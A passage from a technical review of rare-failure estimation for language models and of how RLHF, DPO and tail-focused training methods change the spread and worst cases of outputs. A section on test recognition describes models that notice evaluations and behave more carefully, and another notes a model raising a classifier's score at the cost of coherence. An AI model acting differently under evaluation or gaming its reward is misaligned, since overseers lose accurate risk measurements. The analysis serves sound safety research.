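Importance sampling works poorly if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. If the original occasionally produces a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never produces, that harm will usually be missing from the sample, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the two models and choosing the mixture that best matches the original's harmful answers. They still need access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of proprietary models rarely have. They also haven't tested the method on reasoning models or longer conversations.

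A risk estimate for one prompt may not apply to the next. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the riskiest rewording. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because 10,000 draws are plenty to check the 19% figure but too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

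They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the risk of the remaining 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. Real users may ask for something that the test didn't cover in any wording.

### Finding rare failures from outside

Eshra and colleagues developed a method, RareTrap, for testers who can only send prompts and read answers. It starts from a list of random numbers and uses a small open model's vocabulary to turn them into a 40-token prompt. This gives the tester a precisely defined distribution of prompts, though most of the prompts are strange strings of words.

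The tester sends 1,000 of these prompts, ranks the answers by severity and keeps the worst tenth. Small random changes to the kept prompts produce new ones, and the tester accepts a new prompt only if its answer is at least as severe as the current threshold. The process repeats with a higher threshold each time. Because each threshold keeps one tenth of the distribution, the probability of reaching the final level is

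0.1^j × (share of the last set that reaches it)

where j is the number of intermediate thresholds.

One test counted an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure, since an answer that long wastes computing power and may never reach a conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling would have found about one failure in that many. GPT-5.4's estimated rate was 1.3%, but the two rates can't be compared fairly because the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort.

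Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the results agreed in all four. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. Their implementation can also give biased results when many answers have exactly the same severity.

The choice of prompts is a larger problem, because generating them with a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say the figures can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but not to predict how often a failure will occur in real use. So far they have measured only excessive length and repetition, which a program can score. Measuring harmful advice would require a judge, and the search would then move towards any answers the judge wrongly marked as severe.

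### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a model may notice signs of a test, such as an implausible story or a fake website, and behave more carefully. For example, a model might recognise 90% of tests and mistake 10% of real conversations for tests. If it never fails when it detects a test, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 conversations, its failure rate will be one in 10,000 in testing and nine in 10,000 in use. A larger test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

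The error can also go the other way. An agent that believes a website is a mock-up may submit a form it would otherwise have left alone. The test then overstates the risk if the website is a mock-up, but if the website is real, the agent's mistake causes the harm.

More sophisticated statistics don't solve this problem. Extrapolation extends a trend in test results, which the model has already shifted by behaving differently in testing. Importance sampling corrects for drawing samples from an unsafe version of the model, but it still estimates how the original model responds to the test prompt. RareTrap's strange prompts may be especially easy for a model to distinguish from real ones.

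Developers can reduce the difference between tests and live use by testing on past conversations from real users, although an agent may still notice that its tools are simulated. They can also compare the rates of minor, common failures in each. If the live rate is much higher, the test probably understates rare failures too. Similar rates are weaker evidence that the test is accurate, since a model may be careful only when the stakes look high. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the risk of live queries. This could give the developer some warning before the worst failures occurred, though not before anyone used the model.

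## How preference optimization changes the spread of outputs

The way a developer trains a model partly determines how often the finished model fails. Preference optimization rewards a model for its average output, so any change in the spread of outputs is a side effect. Researchers have good evidence that models' answers become more alike after post-training, some evidence that their scores vary less, and very little about what happens to their worst outputs.

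### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

RLHF and DPO both aim to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution of outputs that does this best. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, which means that

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

has the same value for every output y. Solving for π gives

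π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The smaller β is, the steeper the growth.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first. The usual reward model sets the difference between their rewards to the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, the first answer becomes exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as the second, so the trained model gives it about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues prove the general result, in which training raises the share of people who prefer each answer to the power 1/β. The table gives the trained model's probability of choosing the preferred answer:

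| People who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Whether this amplification is harmful depends on why people disagreed. If the 40% who chose the second answer were mistaken, amplification corrects their errors, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this may be random error. But if the 40% have different needs or opinions, the model now almost never gives them the answer they wanted. The two cases look the same in the training data, which records people's choices but not their reasons.

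One model trained with DPO kept reusing the name Amelia when it wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also strings of nonsense. Slocum and colleagues instead gave a separate weight to the part of the KL penalty that rewards variety. In the two-answer example, doubling that weight would lower the first answer's share from 98% to 88%, and a weight of 1 would restore the share to 60%. High weights reduced quality, however, and intermediate values gave the best results.

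Variety can fall even without a difference in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that if two answers earn the same reward, the ideal trained model keeps the starting model's ratio between their probabilities. If a mathematics problem has two valid methods and the starting model uses one nine times as often, the trained model will do the same, whatever the value of β. A better training algorithm wouldn't help, because it would only get closer to a concentrated target. Their remedy raises the rewards of good outputs that the starting model rarely produces, until all good outputs are equally likely. In their tests on language and chemistry models, this increased diversity without lowering quality.

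### What the formula implies for bad outputs

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how preference optimization should change models A and B. Suppose the reward is the output score divided by 100 and β is 0.1. If A has an even chance of scoring 70 or 90 on each prompt, training would raise the share of 90s to 88%. Its mean would rise from 80 to 87.6, and its variance would fall from 100 to 42. If B has a 1% risk of scoring zero on each prompt, training would cut that risk to about three in a million. B's worst 1% of outputs would then average almost 81 instead of 0. Under these assumptions, training on average reward improves the mean, the variance and the lower tail together.

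B improves only if the reward model gives the zeros a low reward. If it gives them the same reward as the ordinary outputs, their share stays at 1%. If it mistakenly gives them a perfect 100, their share rises to about 6%.

The starting model must also be able to give a good answer to the prompt. If B's zeros all come from one prompt in a hundred that it always fails, training has no better answer to promote, and by this formula nothing changes. A real network can apply what it learns from one prompt to another, so the formula underestimates the improvement, but it helps explain why preference optimization may reduce occasional failures more than systematic ones.

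The formula also never reduces an output's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only in this sense. When 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the other keeps a probability of about one in a million, so hardly any user will see it. But B's zeros, at three in a million, would appear about 3,000 times in a billion answers.

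### Does maximising the average cause collapse?

Slocum and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause is the maximisation of average reward, and that the penalty only slows the collapse. Their argument concerns how probabilities change during training. In a simple model of learning, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

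d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

An outcome's learning signal is p × a, where p is its current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers make up the other half and earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5, and their learning signals are 0.15 and 0.10. The first answer's probability therefore grows faster although the answer is no better, and its growing lead increases its share of later updates.

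This is a convincing reason to expect some loss of variety, but Sinha and colleagues overstate the divergence by calling it exponential. As wrong answers become rarer, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of every correct answer approaches zero, so the drift slows. The equation also leaves out the effect of the KL penalty. With unlimited training, the penalty would return two equally good answers to their starting ratio, but without it nothing would bring them back. The two explanations therefore describe different situations, and a developer who uses a very light penalty may have both problems.

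Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often it occurs, which makes the outcomes' probabilities proportional to their rewards. They tested this on a grid with several equally good endpoints. A standard algorithm settled on one of them, while the modified version found them all. But proportional probabilities would suit model A poorly, because 44% of its outputs would still score 70, compared with 12% under the KL formula. The method suits tasks in which bad answers receive little or no reward. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of frequent low-scoring outputs by changing only the rewards of good outputs.

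The preferences themselves may also favour sameness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which people tended to prefer answers to which a language model already assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would still push the language model towards conventional answers.

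### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Chat models are usually trained in several stages, so comparing the first version with the last doesn't show which stage reduced the variety of outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the versions saved after each stage. They tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt at temperature 0.6. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance in meaning between the answers, excluding any reasoning that came before them.

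The models took three routes from the same base model. Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that include automatic checks of the answers. The six RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

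| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

On both full routes, most of the loss of variety came before preference optimization began. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. DPO then removed little from Think because little variety was left.

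This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and it recovered a median of 40% of that loss. Instruct therefore had more training as well as different data, and its DPO data also differed. Think and Instruct ended at similar levels of diversity, so broader data seems to have affected when the loss occurred more than how large it was in the end.

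The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so it tests the argument that maximising average reward leads to collapse. Think became slightly more diverse at this stage, and RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity, which suggests that the pressure towards collapse can be weak over a training run of practical length. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in this stage alone, probably because the reward reinforced the most common correct method.

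RL-Zero's outputs were varied but considerably worse than Instruct's and Think's. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model picked Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but picked RL-Zero's only about half the time.

Whether outputs appear more or less varied also depends on the measure. On story writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

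Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning before they answered. Accuracy fell by up to 32% on some tasks, but diversity barely recovered. The models had therefore learned to give less varied answers, and users couldn't undo this by asking for direct answers.

A simpler experiment also points to supervised training as a source of the narrowing. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested two older open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, on 15 tasks such as choosing a random digit, with 100 different lead-ins to each answer. The base models favoured different numbers depending on the lead-in. After SFT, each model had nearly the same preferences for every lead-in, and these closely matched the preferences its base model had shown with one particular lead-in. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly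 concentrated probability further on the favourites, though not when the task was to choose a number from 1 to 500.

### Errors removed and alternatives lost

Losing variety is an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. To separate genuine narrowing from the removal of errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, for example, half of the loss would come from genuine narrowing and half from removing errors.

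On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, about 83% of the lost diversity came from losing acceptable answers rather than mistakes. The share was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tests, 38% on MBPP (basic programming problems), and under 10% on HumanEval (also programming). The same training can therefore remove mostly mistakes on one task and mostly acceptable answers on another.

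The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing. It compares programs by overall similarity in meaning. In a separate comparison of structure, Think's correct programs were fairly similar, while the base model's varied. The method also requires at least two correct answers per prompt, so it excludes problems that a model hardly ever solves.

On GSM8K, reliability rose sharply as diversity fell. The base model answered 56% of the problems correctly on a single attempt, and Think answered 93%. But every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The main gain was therefore in reliability, as with the Qwen model trained on business tasks.

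Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points with 16 answers, but Think's by only 0.4. Voting gets a problem right when the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so most of Think's remaining errors must be on problems where it usually gives the same wrong answer or rarely finds the right one.

The trade-off was similar on HumanEval. Think solved 87.7% of the problems on one attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct, but over 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% at least once, compared with 95.7% for Think. A programmer who can test several candidate programs might prefer Instruct, while one who will use the first program would choose Think.

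On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, majority voting made every model less accurate. Voting amplifies a model's most common answer, which on these questions was often the misconception. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a vote among 15 independent answers will be right about 79% of the time. If it has a 40% chance and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the vote will be right only 21% of the time.

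Karouzos and colleagues argue that voting hurt the Think model on TruthfulQA because diversity collapse amplified an error. Think did lose 79% of the base model's diversity on that benchmark. But voting also hurt the models that had kept most of their diversity, so narrowing after training can't be the whole cause. Presumably, some of the misconceptions came from the base model's training text and were already dominant in that model.

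### Fewer choices at each step

Whole answers differ because a model can choose different tokens at each step. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the range of these choices with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2, which would fall to about 1.4 if the probabilities were always 90% and 10%.

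In tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3, the chat versions had branching factors two to five times lower than the base models. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Even with a constant factor of 1.2, a 100-token passage would have the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely versions, although many of them might mean the same thing.

The opening words of an answer seem to account for much of the fall in branching factor. In one test, a small chat model occasionally supplied a word when a large base model was unsure how to continue, mostly near the beginning. The base model's branching factor also fell. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that training steers models towards predictable kinds of answer they could already write.

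In story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another group of models, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, lowered it further to 2.17. Preference optimization therefore reduces variety beyond what SFT does, but its share of the total reduction varies between models.

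The equal results for DPO and PPO fit the theory that both methods aim at the same distribution. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved more variety. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found similar overall diversity after four kinds of preference training on LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. The methods differed more clearly on a measure based on meaning alone.

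An agent with a low branching factor in a test where nothing goes wrong may still behave less predictably when a tool fails. When Yang and colleagues told models that an event had invalidated part of their plan, the branching factor rose again, most sharply in the less heavily aligned models.

### Whether scores vary less

All these results describe how much outputs differ from each other, not how much their quality varies. When outputs are scored 0 or 1, the total variance in scores depends only on the mean, so it is more useful to measure how much of that variance is among answers to the same question.

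In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much benchmark scores varied across repeated full runs at temperature 1. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, with versions trained further by six methods, including DPO. The standard deviation of the scores fell on several tests, including general instructions, knowledge, mathematics and code. But two of the methods, KTO and SimPO, lowered accuracy on the knowledge test, so a model can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time.

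The mathematics result is hard to interpret. Before the extra training, the model averaged 64.4% on 1,319 GSM8K problems, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. If the answers varied independently, the standard deviation at that average would be at most 1.3 points. Some factor must therefore have affected many answers in the same run, and the extra training may have reduced that effect rather than the ordinary variation between answers.

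Yang and colleagues provide better evidence on variation within questions. They had models answer 200 science and mathematics questions many times at temperature 0.6. The standard deviation for single answers was 27.8 points for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 16.4 for the chat version. Sampling alone couldn't make a total score over 200 questions vary this much, so these figures appear to be the average variation on individual questions.

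The two versions had almost the same accuracy, 78.0% and 78.5%, so their total variance was almost the same too. If the chat version varied less within questions, it must have varied more between them, with more questions it nearly always got right and more it nearly always got wrong. Alignment had made the model more like agent D, which always fails on the same tasks, without making it noticeably more accurate.

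The chat version was also less sensitive to its sampling settings. With the temperature raised to 1 and no cut-off for improbable tokens, its accuracy fell only to 75.9%, compared with 63.5% for the base model. A company that needs random sampling would benefit from this stability, even though the two models do equally well when sampling is less random.

Variance is also lower in models that reason at length before answering. A version of Llama-3-70B trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 14.3 points, slightly below the chat version. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation was 36.4 points for the base version, 31.5 for the chat version and 27.1 for the reasoning version. Accuracy rose from 54% to 63% to 66% in the same order, which could explain part of the drop. The reasoning versions were also created through supervised training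 on another model's outputs, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of preference optimization.

Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this variance, but their figures support that only among models of the same size. The large and small reasoning models both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation was 14.3 for the large model and 27.1 for the small one. So a developer who wants to know how much quality varies needs to score the outputs.

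### Models that are too diverse

Not every chat model has too little variety. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with human populations by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If four answers are equally popular, two random people will agree 25% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself 100% of the time, so the ratio of its agreement rate to the human rate is 4. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is over-dispersed, or more varied than the people it is supposed to represent.

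One study tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three gave answers that were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

On programming problems, two Gemma models wrote programs that were too uniform in structure compared with programs written by people, while two Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied. Typical ratios between the models' variety and people's ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Mode collapse is therefore common but not universal, and the same model can be too uniform on one kind of task and too varied on another.

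Some of the models' extra variety may have come from different mistakes rather than different good solutions. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problems, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python code. Repeating the comparison with only correct programs would be useful.

Further supervised training on human answers brought the models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the typical ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

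Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore reproduce its variety.

This doesn't extend to preference optimization, which aims to maximise a reward. In the two-answer example with β at 0.1, collecting more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 60% of people who prefer the first answer, but the ideal model would still give that answer 98% of the time.

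### Worst outputs before and after training

None of these studies of preference optimization reports the average score of the worst 1% or 5% of outputs before and after training. Karouzos, Yang, Samanta, Skobelev and their colleagues mainly measured diversity. Song and colleagues measured the variance of scores, as Yang and colleagues did in part of their study. Song and colleagues also reported the gap between the best and worst runs of a benchmark, but each run's score is an average over many questions, so the worst run may not contain any disastrous answers.

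Janiak and colleagues come closest to measuring harmful outputs. They compared a supervised version of LLaMA-7B with versions that also received preference training, using prompts that included harmful requests. DPO and PPO had the best safety results, while ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one step, did much worse on unfamiliar safety datasets. People agreed with the judge model on 98.4% of the safety decisions they checked. These results are useful evidence that the training method affects how often a model behaves unsafely. But the safety score also counts needless refusals, and it doesn't separate slightly inappropriate answers from dangerous ones.

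Schwarzer and Niekum compared the high-risk end before and after training, but they tested supervised training and their own method, not preference optimization. Supervised training greatly reduced the probability of forbidden words. Its effect on forecasts of the highest risk was much less reliable. In three of four sets of results, the forecast error fell by factors of 8.9, 1.7 and 1.2, and in the fourth it more than doubled. These figures concern the probability of a single token, so they don't measure how often the models would write a harmful answer.

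Researchers could fill much of this gap with public models. Olmo 3, for example, is available in versions from before and after DPO, so a tester could draw thousands of answers from each to the same prompts and compare the failure rate for each prompt and the average of the worst scores. If DPO cut a failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, 10,000 answers from each version would contain about 100 failures before DPO and 10 after. The judge would have to be independent of the preferences used in training, because the bad outputs most likely to remain or become more common after DPO are those that the preferences rated too highly.

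## Training models to improve their worst outputs

Training that maximises average reward reduces bad outputs only as far as this raises the average. Suppose every output of a model scores 80, and a change in training raises 99% of them to 81 but lowers the other 1% to zero. The average rises from 80 to 80.19, so maximising average reward would favour the change.

A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes most answers slightly more helpful may make a few of them dangerous. If training could adjust each answer separately, it could improve most answers without making any dangerous.

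A model can still give dangerous answers when its safety is scored separately from its helpfulness. Safe RLHF, for example, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers to some prompts can make up for dangerous answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

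### Training on the lowest-scoring outputs

The most direct alternative is to maximise CVaR, the average score of the worst outputs. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RA-RLHF, which generates a batch of outputs from the model, ranks them with a reward model, and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring ones.

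Training on only the worst outputs from the first step could prevent the model from learning. Suppose each output scores 1 or 0, and 10% score 0. If that share falls to 9%, the worst 5% are still all zeros, so the CVaR stays at 0 despite the improvement. RA-RLHF therefore uses whole batches for the first 30 steps and then gradually discards more of the high-scoring outputs. By the end of training, it uses the worst 52 outputs from each batch of 128 in a task with film reviews and the worst 26 in a task with Wikipedia comments.

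In the first task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to complete film reviews as positively as possible. On the hardest prompts, which were the openings of very negative reviews, standard RLHF reached an average sentiment score of −1.16 and RA-RLHF reached −0.44. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Two further experiments, each with a single training run per method, also report the average over all prompts:

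| | Average reward, all prompts | Average reward, hardest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (GPT-J), standard RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 |
| Film reviews (GPT-J), RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 |
| Avoiding toxic text (GPT-2), standard RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 |
| Avoiding toxic text (GPT-2), RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 |

The overall average also rose, which is surprising because standard RLHF tries to maximise that average. This may be because RA-RLHF moved further from the starting model. The average rewards don't include the KL penalty, and the RA-RLHF models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Standard RLHF with a lighter penalty might have achieved some of the same gains.

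The scores also missed obvious problems. One review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This scored +0.69, compared with −1.50 for the standard model's continuation, but the finished review contradicts itself. The same classifier supplied the training reward and scored the results, so its scores couldn't show that the model had learned to raise them at the expense of coherence.

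The "tail" in these results consists of the hardest prompts, not the worst of many answers to the same prompt. It also covers a much larger share of outputs than a company worried about rare disasters would want. Model B has a better CVaR than model A for any share above about 7.4%, so training on the worst 40% or 20% would still favour model B, which has the zeros.

### Constraining quantiles and whole distributions

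Quantile-guided alignment, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Expectations*, sets a target for a chosen quantile and enforces it by adding a term to the reward. For example, requiring the 1% quantile to be at least 60 means that less than 1% of outputs may score below 60. That share is an average in which each output below 60 counts as 1 and every other output as 0. A developer can therefore subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of each output below 60 and train as usual. With any penalty above 19 points, model B's average would fall below model A's.

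In tests on conversation and code generation, Wang and colleagues found that the method considerably improved quality at the targeted quantiles and maintained overall performance. However, a quantile target doesn't limit how bad the outputs below it are. A model could meet the target of 60 and still score zero on 0.9% of its outputs, which CVaR would reflect.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to improve the whole distribution of harm. Their method, RAD, starts from Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the new model and the model before reinforcement learning. It sorts each model's outputs by cost and compares the costs at every quantile q. Training has to satisfy

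∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_old(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight of that quantile and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while CVaR weights count only the most harmful outputs.

Chittepu and colleagues describe this as a dominance constraint, meaning the new model should be at least as safe at every quantile. But the formula counts only the quantiles that improve. Suppose the cost falls by 11 points at 99% of quantiles and rises by 1,000 at the worst 1%. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10.89, which satisfies the constraint at the value they used, κ = 10. The average cost falls by only 0.89, so this model would have failed a comparable limit on average cost. The paper's guarantee of lower risk requires the new model to be no worse at any quantile, which the constraint encourages but doesn't enforce. CVaR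 weights reduce the problem because they prevent improvements to ordinary outputs from making up for a worse tail.

The choice of weights also mattered in the experiments, which used Qwen2.5-3B and three training runs per method. According to the cost model, 55% of answers were safe before reinforcement learning, 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version also had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but it reduced the average cost by about 8% less, and the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's answers as more helpful.

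Three other versions of RAD, which gave more weight to harmful outputs without ignoring the rest, produced safe answers 96% of the time and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. A developer may therefore be able to improve a model's worst outputs without lowering its average quality much.

Because the cost model had guided the training, Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to unfamiliar harmful prompts. It rated the CVaR version's answers better than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and worse in 25%, with the rest ties. These figures varied by seven or eight percentage points between training runs, so the four-point gap is little evidence of an advantage. One of the other versions was rated better than Safe RLHF in 30% of cases and worse in 21%, with less variation between runs.

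### Learning from sampled bad outputs

A model can't learn much from failures it rarely produces. In standard reinforcement learning, training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when that output appears in a batch. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, training with batches of 128 outputs will encounter one about every 78 steps. As the model improves, these direct corrections become rarer.

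RePULSe, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trains a second model to produce the first model's bad outputs. The second model aims to generate each output y with a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(−b · r(y))

where p(y) is the first model's probability of producing the output, r(y) is its reward and b controls how strongly low rewards count. If one output in 10,000 has a reward ten points below the rest and b is 1, that output would make up about 69% of the second model's samples. Including p(y) keeps the search on failures that the first model might actually produce. Training then lowers the first model's probability of writing the sampled failures while continuing to raise its average reward.

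Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a single prompt, "This man is a", with answers of at most two tokens. They could then calculate the exact probability of an answer containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

The researchers then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke harmful answers. They tested each method at several settings, some of which gave fewer bad outputs but a lower average reward. Among the settings with few bad outputs, RePULSe gave the smaller model a higher average reward than the other methods did. It also gave the larger model a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs. The results were similar when the researchers measured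 CVaR, the average reward of the worst fraction of outputs, instead of the share of bad outputs.

This is better evidence than a comparison of one setting per method, because a developer can almost always reduce bad outputs by accepting lower average quality. But the test of each larger model used 10,000 outputs, too few to measure failure rates far below one in 1,000. Bad outputs were also identified using the same reward model that guided the training.

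Each RePULSe update requires samples from both models, so it takes about twice as much computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave RePULSe half as many updates as the other methods. It still did better when training was nearly complete, but the standard methods did better with a lighter KL penalty, which left more to learn. RePULSe may therefore be most useful late in training, once common failures have become rare. It also creates a model trained to produce harmful answers, which a company would have to protect from theft.

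### Why the tail is hard to train on

CVaR training is wasteful because it discards every output outside the tail. A developer has to generate 10,000 outputs to get 100 from the worst 1%. A batch of 128 contains only one or two of these, so each update depends heavily on chance. Using the worst 20% or 40%, as RA-RLHF does, makes training steadier but mixes the very worst outputs with many ordinary ones.

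The reward model may also be least accurate in the tail, because the comparisons it learned from probably include few very bad answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reward model correctly gives all of these a very low score but also gives one to 1% of good answers. About ten of every eleven answers at the bottom will then be good, and a method that trains on the bottom will mostly discourage good answers. If the reward model instead scores some dangerous answers highly, the method won't train on them.

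Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. Because nonsense and irrelevant answers also received low rewards, the researchers set the threshold low enough to exclude most of them, and so missed some harmful outputs.

Reducing the variation between answers can also slow learning. In the reinforcement learning method that Zhao and colleagues used, the model learns by comparing the rewards of different answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all the answers earn the same reward. If a model succeeds 99% of the time, 16 answers to a prompt have an 85% chance of all succeeding. A developer who made answers uniform early in training would lose the comparisons needed to find better ones.

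Most experiments with these methods used small open models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Larger, better-trained models usually start with fewer obvious failures, and Zhao and colleagues expect that this would leave RePULSe's second model with less to learn from.

### Methods that reduce a different variance

Several methods with "variance" or "risk" in their names aren't designed to make repeated answers more equal in quality. One of them, Apple's RVPO, deals with answers that do well on some requirements and badly on others. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) describes the method as changing the goal from "maximize sum" to "maximize consistency", where consistency means that a single answer scores about equally well on every requirement.

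RVPO first rescales the scores for each requirement so that they are comparable across answers to the same prompt. It then combines an answer's M scores, Z₁ to Z_M, with the formula

−(1/k) · log(average of exp(−k · Zⱼ))

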